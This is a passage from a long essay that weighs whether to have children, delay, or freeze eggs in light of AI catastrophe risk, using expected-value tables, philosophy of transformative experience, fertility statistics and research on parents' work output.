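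Suppose, for illustration, that parenthood is worth −2 in each of the first three years and +1 in every year after that. The parents' total is −6 after three years and returns to zero at the end of the ninth. If the risk of catastrophe is spread evenly over 20 years, the chance of one within those nine years is about 0.5% at the lowest reference probability, 4.5% at the middle one and 22.5% at the highest. The hard early years therefore count heavily against having children only for people who are confident that a catastrophe is very near.

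The evidence that the rewards come later is mixed. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, cites surveys in which parents with children at home report lower life satisfaction on average, though their best moments seem better and their worst moments worse. Parents whose children have left home are about as satisfied as people who never had any. These findings fit the claim that parents are less satisfied early on, but not the claim that later rewards make up for it. Other studies found that fathers were more satisfied than childless men, but did not find that mothers were more satisfied than childless women. All these averages include people who had children without much wanting them, so they may be too low for a couple who long for a child.

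Some parents feel the rewards almost at once. Before her first child was born, one woman assumed that having a baby would not be worth it if the world ended within a few years. A month after the birth, she suddenly felt that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. She was expecting her second child when she told the story. Her experience can't be typical of everyone, since many new parents become depressed, but she could not have predicted her own reaction by thinking about it beforehand.

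### What nobody can know beforehand

Paul, a philosopher and mother of two, argues that this ignorance undermines the usual way of deciding. She starts from Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every scientific fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Before that, she could not know whether it would delight or terrify her, so she could not say how much the experience would be worth to her.

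On Paul's view, people without children are in Mary's position. Looking after a niece teaches them how to change a nappy, but not what it is like to have a child of their own. The experience may also change what they care about, so they would judge the result by standards they don't yet have. Calculating an expected value requires a value for each outcome, so Paul concludes that nobody can rationally decide whether to have a child based on what they think it would be like. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, describes a "hole" in the decision where that value would normally go.

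Rules for deciding under ignorance don't solve the problem, because they work without probabilities but still need values for the outcomes. Statistics about other parents could supply those values, but Paul finds the consequences of relying on them bizarre. Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy, would have to remain childless if the average parent were worse off. If the average parent were better off, Anne would have to become a mother even though she has always expected to be miserable as one.

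Paul does not tell people to stay childless. She and the sociologist Kieran Healy called the choice "a leap of faith, not a carefully calibrated rational choice", in a passage that *My thoughts on L. A. Paul’s “Transformative Experience”* (2025) quotes and rejects. She allows people to choose for other reasons, such as wanting an heir or a new experience. An AI catastrophe in year 10 would undermine the first reason, since nobody would be left to inherit anything, but not the second, since the parent would already know what parenthood is like.

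Richard Pettigrew replies that decision theory exists to handle uncertainty, and that people can be uncertain about their own values just as they are about the weather. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, he imagines someone deciding whether to become a parent who sees a survey of people like her, in which 70% value being a parent highly and 30% do not. Without other evidence, she can put her own chance of valuing it highly at 70%. Paul worries that someone who decides this way is following the crowd instead of choosing for herself. Pettigrew answers that she is using other people as evidence about herself. If she learned that the people in the survey were nothing like her, she would stop relying on them.

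With this reply, the 10 in the earlier table becomes an average. If parenthood is worth 16 to people who take to it and −4 to those who don't, and the chance of taking to it is 70%, the average is 0.7 × 16 − 0.3 × 4 = 10. The next table still uses −2 for the doomed years.

| Chance of taking to parenthood | Average value if the world survives | Risk of catastrophe above which parenthood loses |
|---|---|---|
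| 90% | 14 | 88% |
| 70% | 10 | 83% |
| 50% | 6 | 75% |
| 30% | 2 | 50% |
| 20% | 0 | 0% |

With these numbers, parenthood is the better choice for someone facing a 1% risk from AI if they have just over a 20% chance of taking to it. The chance they need rises to 21% at a 10% risk and 30% at a 50% risk. A couple who can't say whether their chance is 25% or 75% would learn more from talking honestly about what they want than from another forecast of AI. The forecast would matter more if they expected the years before a catastrophe to be terrible. If those years were worth −20, parenthood would be the worse choice at a 50% risk, even for people certain to take to it.

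The couple also have some evidence besides surveys. Sharadin argues in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* that what an experience feels like depends on facts about the experience and the person having it, which that person can find out beforehand. Someone who copes badly after two nights of broken sleep knows something about how they might handle a baby's first year. Paul seems right that such facts won't reveal exactly what it is like to hold one's own newborn, but the couple can still use them to make a rough estimate.

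Changing values are harder to handle. In Pettigrew's example, someone who now prefers time with friends would come to prefer time with family if she adopted a child. He suggests weighting the values of her present and future selves, then adding them up. If parenthood is worth −2 to her now and 10 to her as a parent, equal weights give 4, but a weight of 0.9 on her present self gives −0.8. Pettigrew doesn't think decision theory can settle the weights. Ignoring the future parent seems narrow-minded, but deferring to her completely would mean living by values that are not yet one's own. A short timeline is a reason to give the future parent less weight, since she may have only a few years to enjoy what she then values.

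In *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, Randell (2023) objects to how Pettigrew measures these values. Under Pettigrew's method, a couple rate parenthood at 7.5 out of 10 if they would be equally content with parenthood or with a gamble that offers a 75% chance of the best life they can imagine and a 25% chance of the worst. Randell argues that the gamble gives the wrong figure when risk is part of what makes an experience valuable, as it is for mountaineers. The risk of becoming a different person may well be part of the value of parenthood, but it is hard to believe that the risk of extinction is.

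### Regret

One respondent asked Yoreth to imagine giving up having children out of fear of AI and then finding that no catastrophe came. People who made that choice could regret it for decades, whereas parents who died in a sudden extinction would have no time to regret having children.

A rule called minimax regret looks at how far each option could leave a person short of the best they might have done, and favours the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. With −2 for the doomed years, parents fall short by 2 if the catastrophe comes, and childless people fall short by 10 if it doesn't, so the rule favours having a child. Häyry's maximin rule sounds just as cautious, but it favours childlessness because −2 is worse than 0. *What you can’t expect when you’re expecting* (2013), a blog post with almost the same title as Paul's paper, points out that such a play-it-safe rule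 could require Suzy to stay childless although she believes she would love to have a baby. Both minimax regret and maximin ignore probabilities, so neither is a good substitute for the sums in the tables.

Other people's regrets are also hard to interpret. Parents who admit they regret having children risk being shamed for it, so a couple will probably hear about fewer regrets than there are. Parents also grow attached to the life they have, like the woman in McMahan's example who is glad of her choice of university. Childless people can speak more freely about what they missed, although according to Paul's argument they cannot know exactly what it was.

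### Fear and grief

Fear reduces the value of parenthood even if no catastrophe happens. In the first table, a 10% risk of catastrophe lowers that value from 10 to 8.8. If having a child also added years of dread worth −3, whether or not the world survived, the total would fall to 5.8. The dread would then lower the value by more than twice as much as the danger does. Only the additional dread counts, because people without children fear extinction too. Parents can do little about the risk, but they may be able to reduce the dread by seeing a therapist or spending less time in places where everyone talks about doom.

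One of Yoreth's respondents thought the sense that everyone online was panicking came mostly from a feedback loop, with people picking up each other's feelings. A frightened person can check in three ways whether their decision rests on a judgement about risk or on distress. If they would refuse to have a child at a 10% risk, they can ask whether they would have one at 1%. If they would still refuse and feel just as afraid, their decision depends little on the forecast. They can also imagine a doctor telling them that any child of theirs would have a 10% chance of dying suddenly at about age ten from an inherited disease. If they would accept that risk but not the same risk from AI, they can ask why. The reason may be a good one, such as the fear of a slow catastrophe, or it may be the vividness of the story. Finally, they can write down an estimate of the risk on a calm day and another after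 a week of bad news. If the second is three times as high and they can't name any new evidence, the increase mostly reflects their mood.

Calm people can be just as wrong, since many of them, as Mowshowitz observes, live as if the risk did not exist.

Distress can be a sound reason not to have a child, but someone who raises their estimate of AI risk because they are frightened, and then also treats the fear as a drawback of parenthood, has counted it twice. A person who has barely slept for weeks should see a doctor before making a decision that is hard to reverse, such as sterilisation.

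Yoreth also asked how parents could look at their children and not mourn them from the first day. A father replied that his daughter would die eventually with or without AI, and that he didn't mourn her now because there was so much else about her to pay attention to. The C. S. Lewis passage in *Raising children on the eve of AI* ends with a similar thought, that bombs may break people's bodies but "need not dominate our minds". These remarks don't make the danger smaller but are about how to live with it, which some people will find they can't do.

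Jurkovic grieves for children he has not had. Paul holds that deep sadness at being unable to have a child is not rational if it rests on what having one would have been like, since the person cannot know that. She admits that this conclusion is disturbing, but says the sadness is neither wrong nor blameworthy. Her point does not rule out grief over the end of a plan Jurkovic has had for years or the loss of an ordinary future, since he knows well enough what those meant to him.

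### When partners disagree about the risk

A reader told Jurkovic that he could raise a family but didn't want to. They argued about what "having a family" means until they found that she put the chance of AI killing his family within 20 years at far below 1%, while he put it above 50%. Couples can avoid such a misunderstanding if, before they talk, each partner writes down what they expect to happen, by when, and how likely it is.

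They can then check whether the break-even point lies between their estimates, since their difference matters only if it does. If she says 1% and he says 30%, and both accept the first table with −2 for the doomed years, parenthood is worth 9.9 by her estimate and 6.4 by his, so they don't need to agree on the risk. If the break-even point does lie between their estimates, they may still disagree more about what those ten years would be like than about the risk.

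Sometimes AI risk is not the real reason a couple disagrees about having a child. A man who cites it as his reason to wait can ask himself whether he would want to start trying for a baby this year if someone proved tomorrow that AI was safe. If not, refuting every argument about extinction wouldn't change his mind, and it would be kinder to tell his partner so. She can ask herself whether she would still want a child if the risk turned out to be 50%. If she would, proof that the danger is real would make no difference to her, so she has no reason to keep asking him for it.

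If the risk does matter, averaging the partners' estimates of it is fair only when both have looked at the evidence with similar care. If one has read much more about AI, that partner should explain their reasons and the other should take time to consider them. They can also agree on what would change each of their minds and set a date to talk again, so that the subject does not come up constantly.

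A couple may still disagree, and they can't compromise on whether to have a child. If one partner agrees only to end the argument, they will have to help raise a child for about two decades with whatever dread they already felt. A partner who gives up a wanted child because of the other's forecast may resent it for even longer, especially if the forecast proves wrong. Some couples will separate over this, as couples did over having children long before AI.

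## Having a child now, later or leaving it open

A couple who can't decide this year whether to have a child can wait, and in a few years they may know more about AI. Economists use the term "option value" for what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more.

Suppose a man wants a house that is worth 100 to him, but would be worth −60 if the government built a motorway beside it. He puts the chance of a motorway at 25%, and the government will announce its decision in a year. Buying today is worth 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 60 = 60. If he waits, he will buy only if there is no motorway, so waiting is worth 0.75 × 100 = 75. The option value is the difference, 15.

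If the motorway would lower the value of the house only to 40, he would buy it anyway, so waiting for the announcement would gain him nothing. If there is a 30% chance that someone else will buy the house first, waiting is worth only 0.7 × 75 = 52.5, so he should buy today.

Waiting for news about AI likewise helps only if the news could change the couple's decision and they can still have a child when it comes. Some couples don't notice that no news would change their decision. For example, a couple who think that even a life cut short by extinction is worth starting, and who fear nothing worse, would have a child whatever they learned about the probability. If they instead valued a life that ends in a catastrophe at −400, as in an earlier example, they would decide against having a child if they learned that the risk was above 20%.

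### Advice to wait and advice to hurry

Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's experimental arm, said on a podcast in 2023 that people without children should maybe wait a couple of years for "a bit of certainty". In the transcript, The Singju Post's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, he listed economic trouble, geopolitics and climate change alongside AI, and extinction was not his main worry. He told people who already had children to go and kiss them. Palmer's *Hold off from having kids* (2023) reported his advice as a much firmer warning.

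Gawdat did not say what would count as certainty. When he returned to the podcast in August 2025, he was more pessimistic. Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027* reports that he expected a dystopia lasting 12 to 15 years, starting in 2027. A woman who was 33 when she took his first advice would be between 49 and 52 when it ended.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, suggests waiting for brain-computer interfaces like those of Elon Musk's Neuralink before having children, because young children's brains are so adaptable, according to Tech Times UK's *Meta's AI Boss Is Putting off Parenthood* (2026). But nobody knows when such a device will be suitable for a small child, and a couple who wait for it without a deadline may wait too long.

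One of Yoreth's respondents gave the opposite advice, that people who are going to have children should have them sooner. Parents who start now are more likely to enjoy the later rewards of parenthood, and if AI changes life quickly, their children will be older by then, which will leave them more attention to spare. Waiting also doesn't help the child if the danger would come at the same time anyway. If a catastrophe came in 2040, a child born in 2027 would have had 13 years, and one born in 2031 would have had nine.

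This is good advice for a couple who would have a child given the current risk, but it doesn't help a couple who are unsure whether they would.

### What delay costs

Habbema, Eijkemans and colleagues (2015), in *Realizing a desired family size*, simulated 10,000 couples to find out how late they could start trying for children. The table gives the latest age at which the woman could start trying for each chance of success. In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), a laboratory fertilises the eggs and a doctor transfers an embryo to the womb.

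| Chance of the desired family | One child | Two children | Three children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% without IVF | 32 | 27 | 23 |
| 90% with IVF | 35 | 31 | 28 |
| 75% without IVF | 37 | 34 | 31 |
| 75% with IVF | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| 50% without IVF | 41 | 38 | 35 |
| 50% with IVF | 42 | 39 | 36 |

IVF lets couples who want a 90% chance start about three to five years later, and most others one or two years later, which is less than many people expect. The simulation assumes that couples complete three cycles if they need them, but many stop earlier. It uses Dutch success rates from 2013 and leaves out frozen eggs. If more young women are infertile than the model assumes, couples who want a 90% chance without IVF would need to start three or four years earlier than it estimates.

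Waiting another year to try for children lowers the chance of success more as people get older. In *Notes on Habbema et al. (2015)* (colah, 2021), a man approaching 30 reads the values off the charts and finds that at some ages one more year lowers the chance by ten percentage points. He also rejects the common belief that men needn't worry. A man's chances depend on his partner's age, he argues, and partners tend to be close in age.

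Couples differ widely around these averages. Stulp, Granholm and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the postponement in the age at first attempt to conceive*, ran a newer simulation without IVF. Couples with low fertility usually had a child if they started young, because they had many months to try, but they often failed if they started late. Nearly half of the simulated women who started at 40 or later remained childless. Couples who have never tried to conceive don't know whether their fertility is low.

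Even couples who eventually have a child may take longer to conceive, or go through a miscarriage first, if they start later. *Knowledge about the impact of age on fertility* puts the chance of conceiving within a year at 75% for a woman of 30, 66% at 35 and 44% at 40. About 27% of pregnancies at 40 end in miscarriage, compared with 16% at 30 or younger.

### What frozen eggs can and cannot do

A woman who freezes her eggs loses less by waiting to have a child, because the eggs do not age in storage. If she thaws them at 40, her chance of having a child with them is roughly what it was at the age she froze them, although the rest of her body is older.

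Women who freeze their eggs at a younger age are much more likely to have a baby from them. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a study of 299 patients in London who froze eggs between 2008 and 2022 and later returned to use them. After they had used all their embryos, 34% had had a baby. London Women's Clinic, which treated them, reports a rate of 57% for those who froze before 35. *Fertility Preservation in Women with Endometriosis* cites a similar gap among 485 women with endometriosis, with rates of 61.9% for those who froze at 35 or younger and 28.4% for those who were older.

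Success also depends on the number of eggs. Extend Fertility's *Study* reports success for 58.3% of women with fewer than ten eggs and 81.8% of those with 20 or more. The company sells egg freezing, and it counts continuing pregnancies as successes along with births. But Medical Brief also reports a 70% live-birth rate for women under 38 who thawed at least 20 mature eggs. Older women have trouble reaching 20. According to *Planned Oocyte Cryopreservation Following the 2021 French Bioethics Law*, studies found averages of about nine frozen eggs at ages 31 to 35 and about six at 36 to 40.

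All these success rates describe women who returned for their eggs, and most don't. In *Are women cryopreserving enough oocytes for fertility preservation?*, only 12% of 1,100 patients had come back. Some of the others will have conceived without help, some may still return and some will never have a child. A clinic's 57% success rate is therefore not the chance that freezing eggs leads to a baby.

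A round of egg freezing takes about two weeks of hormone injections and a minor operation. It costs several thousand pounds in Britain and often more than $10,000 in the United States, plus storage fees, and many women need more than one round. Women also tend to freeze their eggs late. *Egg freezing a factsheet*, from the British fertility regulator HFEA, gives an average age of 35 in 2023.

Women who have frozen eggs often misjudge their chances of having a child. *Do women accurately predict their odds of having a child* found that only 28.1% estimated their chances correctly and that most were too pessimistic. The women who were too optimistic were older when they froze their eggs and had fewer of them, so those most likely to rely too heavily on their eggs were also the least likely to have a child from them.

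### What a few years would reveal

Forecasts for advanced AI range from the late 2020s to around 2050, partly because they define it differently. A system that passes a set of difficult tests could arrive long before one that does every job better than people. Rewording a survey question can also shift the forecast by decades.

The value of waiting depends heavily on which forecast is right. Someone who expects superhuman AI by 2030 can hope to see within four years whether people keep control of it. People will learn much less in that time if it arrives around 2050, and a woman who is 33 now cannot wait until then to have a child, because she will be 57.

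Experts may also be as divided in three years as they are today. AI improved quickly between the last two rounds of the AI Impacts survey, yet the researchers' mean estimate of the risk hardly changed and their answers still varied widely. More capable systems will settle some arguments about what AI can do, but people who disagree about whether such systems will turn against their developers may draw opposite conclusions from the same incident.

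Four years without an AI catastrophe would be very little evidence that the risk is low, because humanity would very probably survive them whether the 20-year risk is 1% or 10%. A couple who wait until they feel safer may feel that way only because nothing has happened yet.

Some news would matter much more. Researchers might find a reliable way to check what goals a system has, or governments might agree on limits and enforce them. There could also be bad news, such as a company losing control of a system for months, or AI beginning to design its own successors without supervision. Any of these could happen within four years, but a couple have to judge how likely that is and whether it would change their decision.

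### A 33-year-old considers waiting four years

In the simulation by Habbema and colleagues, a woman has a 90% chance of having one child without IVF if she starts trying at 32 and a 75% chance if she starts at 37. At 33 the chance might be 88%, in which case waiting four years would lower it by 13 percentage points.

Suppose she and her partner value having a child at 100, all things considered, but would value having had the child at −100 if they learned something that reversed their decision. Let *r* be the probability that they learn this within the four years. Trying now is worth 0.88 × [100(1 − *r*) − 100*r*], and waiting is worth 0.75 × 100(1 − *r*).

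Trying now and waiting are equally good when *r* is about 13%. Roughly, by waiting, the couple lose 13% of something worth 100 and gain *r* times the 100 they save by acting on the news. They should try now if they think the chance of news that bad is 5%, and wait if they think it is 25%.

The next table varies the woman's age and how bad it would be to have had the child. The 94% chance at 28 and the 88% chance at 33 are guesses. The other chances come from the simulation.

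| Age now and after waiting | Chance of one child | *r* needed if the mistake is worth −20 | If −100 | If −400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 and 32 | 94%, then 90% | 18% | 4% | 1% |
| 33 and 37 | 88%, then 75% | 42% | 13% | 4% |
| 37 and 41 | 75%, then 50% | 63% | 25% | 8% |

A couple can easily justify waiting at 28, but at 37 waiting is hard to justify unless they fear something much worse than a quick death. Couples who want two children lose more by waiting at 33 than the table shows, because their chances of having both fall faster.

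Prospective parents can't simply pick a high *r*. If they put the risk of catastrophe at 10% today, the estimates they might hold in four years have to average 10%. If they expect their estimate to be higher by then, they already have a reason to raise it now.

Suppose that a catastrophe would make the child's life worth −400, and that the couple think there is a 5% chance they will come to believe the risk is 50%. In the other 95% of cases, their estimate must fall to about 8% to keep the average at 10%. Trying now is then worth 44 and waiting 43, so the two options are nearly equal. If the chance that their estimate rises to 50% is instead 20%, waiting is worth 60 and trying now 44, but only because their estimate would fall to zero in every other case. They are unlikely to learn enough in four years to rule out the risk unless superhuman AI arrives in that time.

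Freezing eggs changes the result more than a slightly better forecast would. If the woman freezes eggs at 33, and 40% of women who fail to conceive at 37 can have a child using such eggs, her chance of having a child after waiting rises from 75% to 85%. Waiting then lowers her chance by three points instead of 13, and if a mistake is valued at −100, the necessary *r* drops from 13% to about 3%. The 40% is an assumption, lower than the clinics' figures for young eggs because some of these women will have problems that younger eggs cannot solve. The couple would still have to decide whether the treatment is worth the money and discomfort.

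### Keeping the choice open

Couples who want to wait can have their fertility tested first. Habbema and colleagues note that the results can range from no chance of conceiving naturally, if both fallopian tubes are blocked or the man has no sperm, to good prospects. A bad result means population averages don't apply to the couple, and waiting could lower their chance of having a child by far more than 13 points. A normal result is encouraging but does not guarantee a child or show how long their fertility will last.

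A couple can also freeze embryos instead of eggs. They then know how many eggs have fertilised, but they can use the embryos only if both still want to. In Britain, either partner can withdraw consent until the embryos are transferred, so a woman who is unsure of the relationship keeps more freedom by freezing at least some unfertilised eggs.

Unlike the 33-year-old, people who would decide today never to have a child can put off the decision without losing a chance they would otherwise have taken. They have good reason to avoid sterilisation while news about AI could still change their minds.

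Everyone else needs to set a date for deciding and a condition that will settle the decision. The 33-year-old and her partner could agree to look again when she is 35, and to start trying then unless a particular event has happened, such as a company losing control of an AI system and failing to recover it for a month. "When things are clearer" is too vague a condition, because two people can disagree for years about whether it has been met. If they are still as uncertain at 35, they will give up more by delaying again than they did the first time, and they will have a reason to expect less from the delay.

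## Effects on work and on other people

The few people whose work might reduce the danger from AI face an extra argument against having children. They will do less of that work while they look after a child, and the work could benefit everyone, including the child.

### Salamon and Habryka

In February 2021, Anna Salamon, a founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, met online to discuss whether people who care about existential risk should have children. Existential risk is the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. The announcement, *Anna and Oliver discuss Children and X-Risk*, summarises both positions.

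Habryka thinks that reducing AI risk depends on some very ambitious plans succeeding. He thinks people tend to stop attempting ambitious things once they have children, and that they become far less free to change plans or experiment.

Salamon thinks most human activity is "fake", meaning that something other than its stated purpose drives it. A person may say he works on AI risk when he mostly wants to calm his fear or feel important. She expects honest work to achieve much more, especially on a subject as confusing as AI. She also suspects that nearly everyone has a deep wish for children, often without knowing it, and that people who go along with that wish have a better chance of doing something real.

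Her argument is harder to test than Habryka's, because anyone who denies wanting children may not have noticed the wish yet. It also gives someone who really doesn't want children no reason to have them. But Habryka too offered only an impression, and one participant asked for data.

### What lists of successful people show

The same participant listed famous parents. Demis Hassabis had his first child at about 29 and Bill Gates at about 40, and the computer scientists David Patterson and Judea Pearl became fathers in their twenties, before their most important work. Another participant, who had looked into the lives of more than a hundred significant people, reported that politicians and entrepreneurs nearly always have children and that most great scientists do.

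Because all the people named were men, someone else spent about an hour checking whether the 100 women on Forbes's 2020 list of the most powerful women had children. Of the 95 for whom they found reliable information, 25 (26%) had none, compared with about 15% of American women. One reader found the small difference encouraging.

The Forbes list is less encouraging than it looks. If 850 of 1,000 equally able women had children, 2% of the childless women became powerful enough for such a list, and motherhood halved that chance to 1%, then on average 3 childless women and 8.5 mothers would succeed. About 26% of the successful women would be childless, the same share as on the Forbes list. But the share could also be 26% if motherhood had no effect and ambitious women were less keen on having children. We cannot tell from the list whether motherhood reduces a woman's chance of success, and many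 of the women on it are not American.

Another problem with lists of men is that a successful father may have done very little of the parenting. Rich parents can also pay for help that a junior researcher can't afford. One participant suggested studying people who wanted children but could not have them, because infertility is less related to ambition than choosing to stay childless is.

### How children affect research output

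Research on academics is more useful because it can compare people's output before and after a birth. Morgan, Way and colleagues (2021), in *The unequal impact of parenthood in academia*, used a large survey of when academics became parents. Future mothers and fathers had published at nearly the same rate in the five years before their first child, which suggests that the later gap opened with the birth. In computer science, the field closest to most technical work on AI risk, mothers published on average 17.6 fewer papers than fathers in the decade after the birth. CU Boulder's *Why do men publish more papers than women* (2021) estimates that closing this gap would take about five years of work.

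*Motherhood derails women's academic careers* reports that eight years after their first child was born, mothers who had stayed in academia had 31% fewer publications than fathers, whose output had not changed. Many other mothers had left research altogether, so this comparison leaves out the largest losses.

Other studies find much smaller effects. *The impact of caring for children on women's research output* found that women researchers published slightly more after a first child, but that a second child reversed the gain. In *Parenthood and care in academia*, Ruberto, Alesci and colleagues (2026) combined earlier studies and found average differences indistinguishable from zero, though those studies disagreed so much that the average means little. Their own survey of 298 academics found no robust link between having children and papers per year. However, they adjusted for care arrangements,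 among other things. Childcare is one of the main ways a child would reduce someone's output, so the adjustment may have removed part of the effect they were looking for.

The parents in that survey reported losing the least productivity when they and their partners did about equal amounts of childcare, and much more when they did most of it themselves. *The relationship between parenting engagement and academic performance*, a survey of 10,445 academic parents, likewise suggests that men who take the lead in childcare lose about as much output as women who do. This is weak evidence, because fewer than 1% of the scientists it targeted gave usable answers. But if it is right, the amount of output a parent loses depends mostly on who does the childcare, and a man who says his research is too important for childcare may just be shifting the loss to his partner.

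### A rough estimate

The effect of having a child on AI risk depends on how many working hours the parent loses, how replaceable the parent is, and how long the work could still matter. The figures here are invented. Suppose a working year is 2,000 hours, and a parent who does most of the childcare loses 1,000 hours in the first year and 500 in each of the next four. The total is 3,000 hours, or one and a half working years. The table assumes no further losses.

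| Years in which the work could matter | Share of working hours lost | Real loss if others would do 90% of the missing work | If others would do 20% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 3% | 24% |
| 10 | 15% | 1.5% | 12% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 0.75% | 6% |

A replaceable member of a large team with 20 years ahead of her loses less than 1% of what she could have contributed, while a researcher with rare skills who expects the outcome to be settled within five years loses about a quarter. The table may understate the loss for mothers. If the gap in computer science is a fair guide, a mother could lose closer to 50% than 15% of ten years' work.

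Paid help would reduce the loss. Rodriguez and Wiblin, who host a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, discussed this in September 2025, when she was six months pregnant and he was already a father. Wiblin thinks that children do well with several caregivers, and that a parent who is attentive about half the time is probably enough for a secure attachment. He is not an expert on child development, but he is right that mothers in the past seldom raised children alone. Paid help cannot prevent the work lost to sickness during pregnancy. Rodriguez was so nauseous for the first three months that she could not work as much as usual.

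Suppose 5,000 people in the world work full time on reducing AI risk, and one in ten of them would be very hard to replace. The work lost to raising children could then be a decisive reason against having them for at most 500 people. Some of those people don't want children, some have partners who would do most of the childcare, and some are young enough to wait. Mowshowitz would make an exception only for a handful of people, so he evidently has an even smaller group in mind. The same argument would favor a long parental leave for an engineer whose job is to make dangerous systems more powerful, because time away from that work could reduce the risk.

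A strict utilitarian could object that even a small loss matters when so much is at stake. Suppose those 5,000 people together lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point over ten years, an average of two in a million each. A parent who loses 1.5% of that contribution, as in the middle row, raises the chance of extinction by three in 100 million. That makes no noticeable difference to her own child's prospects, but in a world of eight billion people it amounts to 240 expected deaths.

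By the same calculation, a two-week holiday would mean about six lives lost. If the calculation is a reason to give up having children, it is also a reason to give up holidays. Both conclusions depend on the one percentage point, which nobody has measured.

### Emergencies and signals of dedication

Some people put much of their normal lives on hold because they regard AI as an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), Salamon argues that whether this makes sense depends partly on how long the emergency will last. Skipping a night's sleep can help with a problem that has to be solved in five hours, but not with one that will take a year.

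Whether long hours make sense also depends on whether people know what to do. A man who will lose his house unless he pays the mortgage may sensibly take a mind-numbing job with long hours. If he had no idea what would save the house, he would do better to stay rested and learn things that might be useful. Salamon thinks AI risk resembles the second case. She would not have been surprised if the most dangerous period were two years away or more than thirty, and she thought nobody had an accurate map of how to make AI safe.

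She therefore wants people to keep their hobbies and friendships, and is "actively not excited" about anyone setting aside romantic or reproductive goals because of AI risk. She admits that her view on these goals is among the hardest to justify. Her general principles do not quite support it, because a baby uses up sleep, money and free time, the resources she wants people to protect. She also worries, based partly on her own experience, that people who set aside their deepest goals lose touch with what they care about. This supports her view, but it probably doesn't apply to someone who is indifferent to having children, though it may apply to someone who longs for them. And a person who now expects the danger within three years and has a tested plan for reducing it could use her principles to justify a much larger sacrifice.

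In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Wise considers it valid for people to make big personal decisions as they like, even if their work suffers, and also valid for them to care more about the work than about their own fulfilment. She doubts that parenthood makes people, especially mothers, more productive. But she thinks it would be corrosive if people in a field came to treat childlessness as a sign of dedication.

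Because good work on AI risk is hard to recognise, people might judge their colleagues' commitment by whether they have children, which is easy to see. Ambitious people might then stay childless for the sake of their reputation, and the field would lose capable people who were unwilling to do so. A participant in the 2021 discussion guessed that children usually take something away from other big projects, that pressure not to have them is still harmful, and that people deny the first claim because they believe the second. The first two claims are compatible, since an employer can admit that parents of small children have less time without thinking less of them.

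### What one more person adds

Some parents say having a child made them care more about the future. One participant in the 2021 discussion felt more motivated to work on existential risk because of their children, but less able to give up an income or move abroad. A reader of Wise's essay, whose first child was three months old, very much wanted to give her a good world and felt weighed down by being unable to ensure it. These are anecdotes from people who already worried about AI. Parents may also care more about their own child's future without doing anything for everyone else's, for example by saving for university or moving to a safer town.

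The child will affect other people too. *Should you have children?* summarises the economist Bryan Caplan's claim in *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids* that an extra person benefits others more than she burdens them. For instance, she may pay taxes that support the old, or have an idea that millions of people can use. Rieder's point about emissions counts against this claim.

AI could reduce both the help a child grows up to give others and the need for that help. A child born in 2027 will be 22 in 2049, and by then machines may do most of the work through which she would have helped strangers. This is why Wiblin doesn't worry about falling birth rates. The child's value to her friends and family depends much less on the labour market.

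One more child would have a tiny effect on AI risk itself. A few companies and governments will make most of the decisions that matter, and one more birth won't change them. Some people hope that children of parents who understand AI will grow up to work on the problem. Suppose such a child has a 1% chance of joining the field and then contributes as much as the average worker in the earlier estimate. That would lower the chance of extinction by one in 50 million, offsetting about two-thirds of the risk added by the parent's lost hours in that example. But it would help only if the danger were still unresolved around 2050. The effect would be far smaller for a child of ordinary parents.

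### How much morality can demand

The 500 or so people for whom the loss could be large still have to decide whether they are obliged to avoid it. The same question arises outside AI. The philosopher Stuart Rachels has argued that having children is immoral because raising one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, money that would do far more good as famine relief.

Bernard Williams gave the classic reason to resist such arguments in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagines George, a chemist with small children and poor job prospects, who is offered work on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal, so a utilitarian would tell George to take it. Williams thinks this ignores that people's deepest commitments are what their lives are about. He argues that expecting George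 to drop his commitments whenever doing so would produce better results overall is an attack on his integrity, meaning what makes him one whole person.

Williams later wrote of "ground projects", which give a person a reason to go on living. He thought it could be unreasonable to ask anyone to give up such a project for the general good. Raising a family is a ground project for many people, but not for someone only mildly interested in children, so Williams's argument does little to show that asking that person to forgo them would be unreasonable.

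A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can answer that the people who would die in a catastrophe also have projects, and would lose all of them. It seems self-indulgent to protect one researcher's wish for a family if 240 people would die as a result. If she could save 240 particular people from a fire by giving up parenthood, many would think she should at least consider it very seriously.

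Peter Railton gives a more accommodating reply in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). He separates what makes an act right from how people should think when they decide. A man who calculates the benefit to the world before every visit to his wife will probably be a bad husband, and may do less good overall than one who simply loves her. A consequentialist can therefore approve of deep attachments, including to children. This is close to Salamon's view that people work better if they don't suppress what they want most. But the argument depends on the facts about each person, and it doesn't justify having children if a researcher would work just as well without them.

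In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Scheffler proposes letting people give their own interests more weight than a stranger's, up to some limit. If having a family matters to the researcher as much as her own life, the earlier figures would justify it only if she gave her own interests at least 240 times the weight of a stranger's. That is a large multiple, but few people condemn the holiday that the same method equates with six lost lives. Most people already reject either the figures or the idea that anyone must live by them, and they have no reason to treat having children differently.

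Williams's argument also protects the choice to work instead of having children. If a researcher has built her life around her work and would rather do it than raise a child, her parents' wish for grandchildren gives them no stronger claim on those years than a utilitarian has.

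## Retirement savings, education and other long-term plans

A man of 30 who pays into a pension gives up money now for an old age that AI may prevent. Three questions help to decide how far AI risk should alter a plan like his:

1. How late does the benefit come? A long wait leaves more time for a catastrophe to happen first.
2. How easily can he reverse the step? Someone who stops saving for two years can make up for it later, at a price. Someone who smokes for twenty years may not get his health back.
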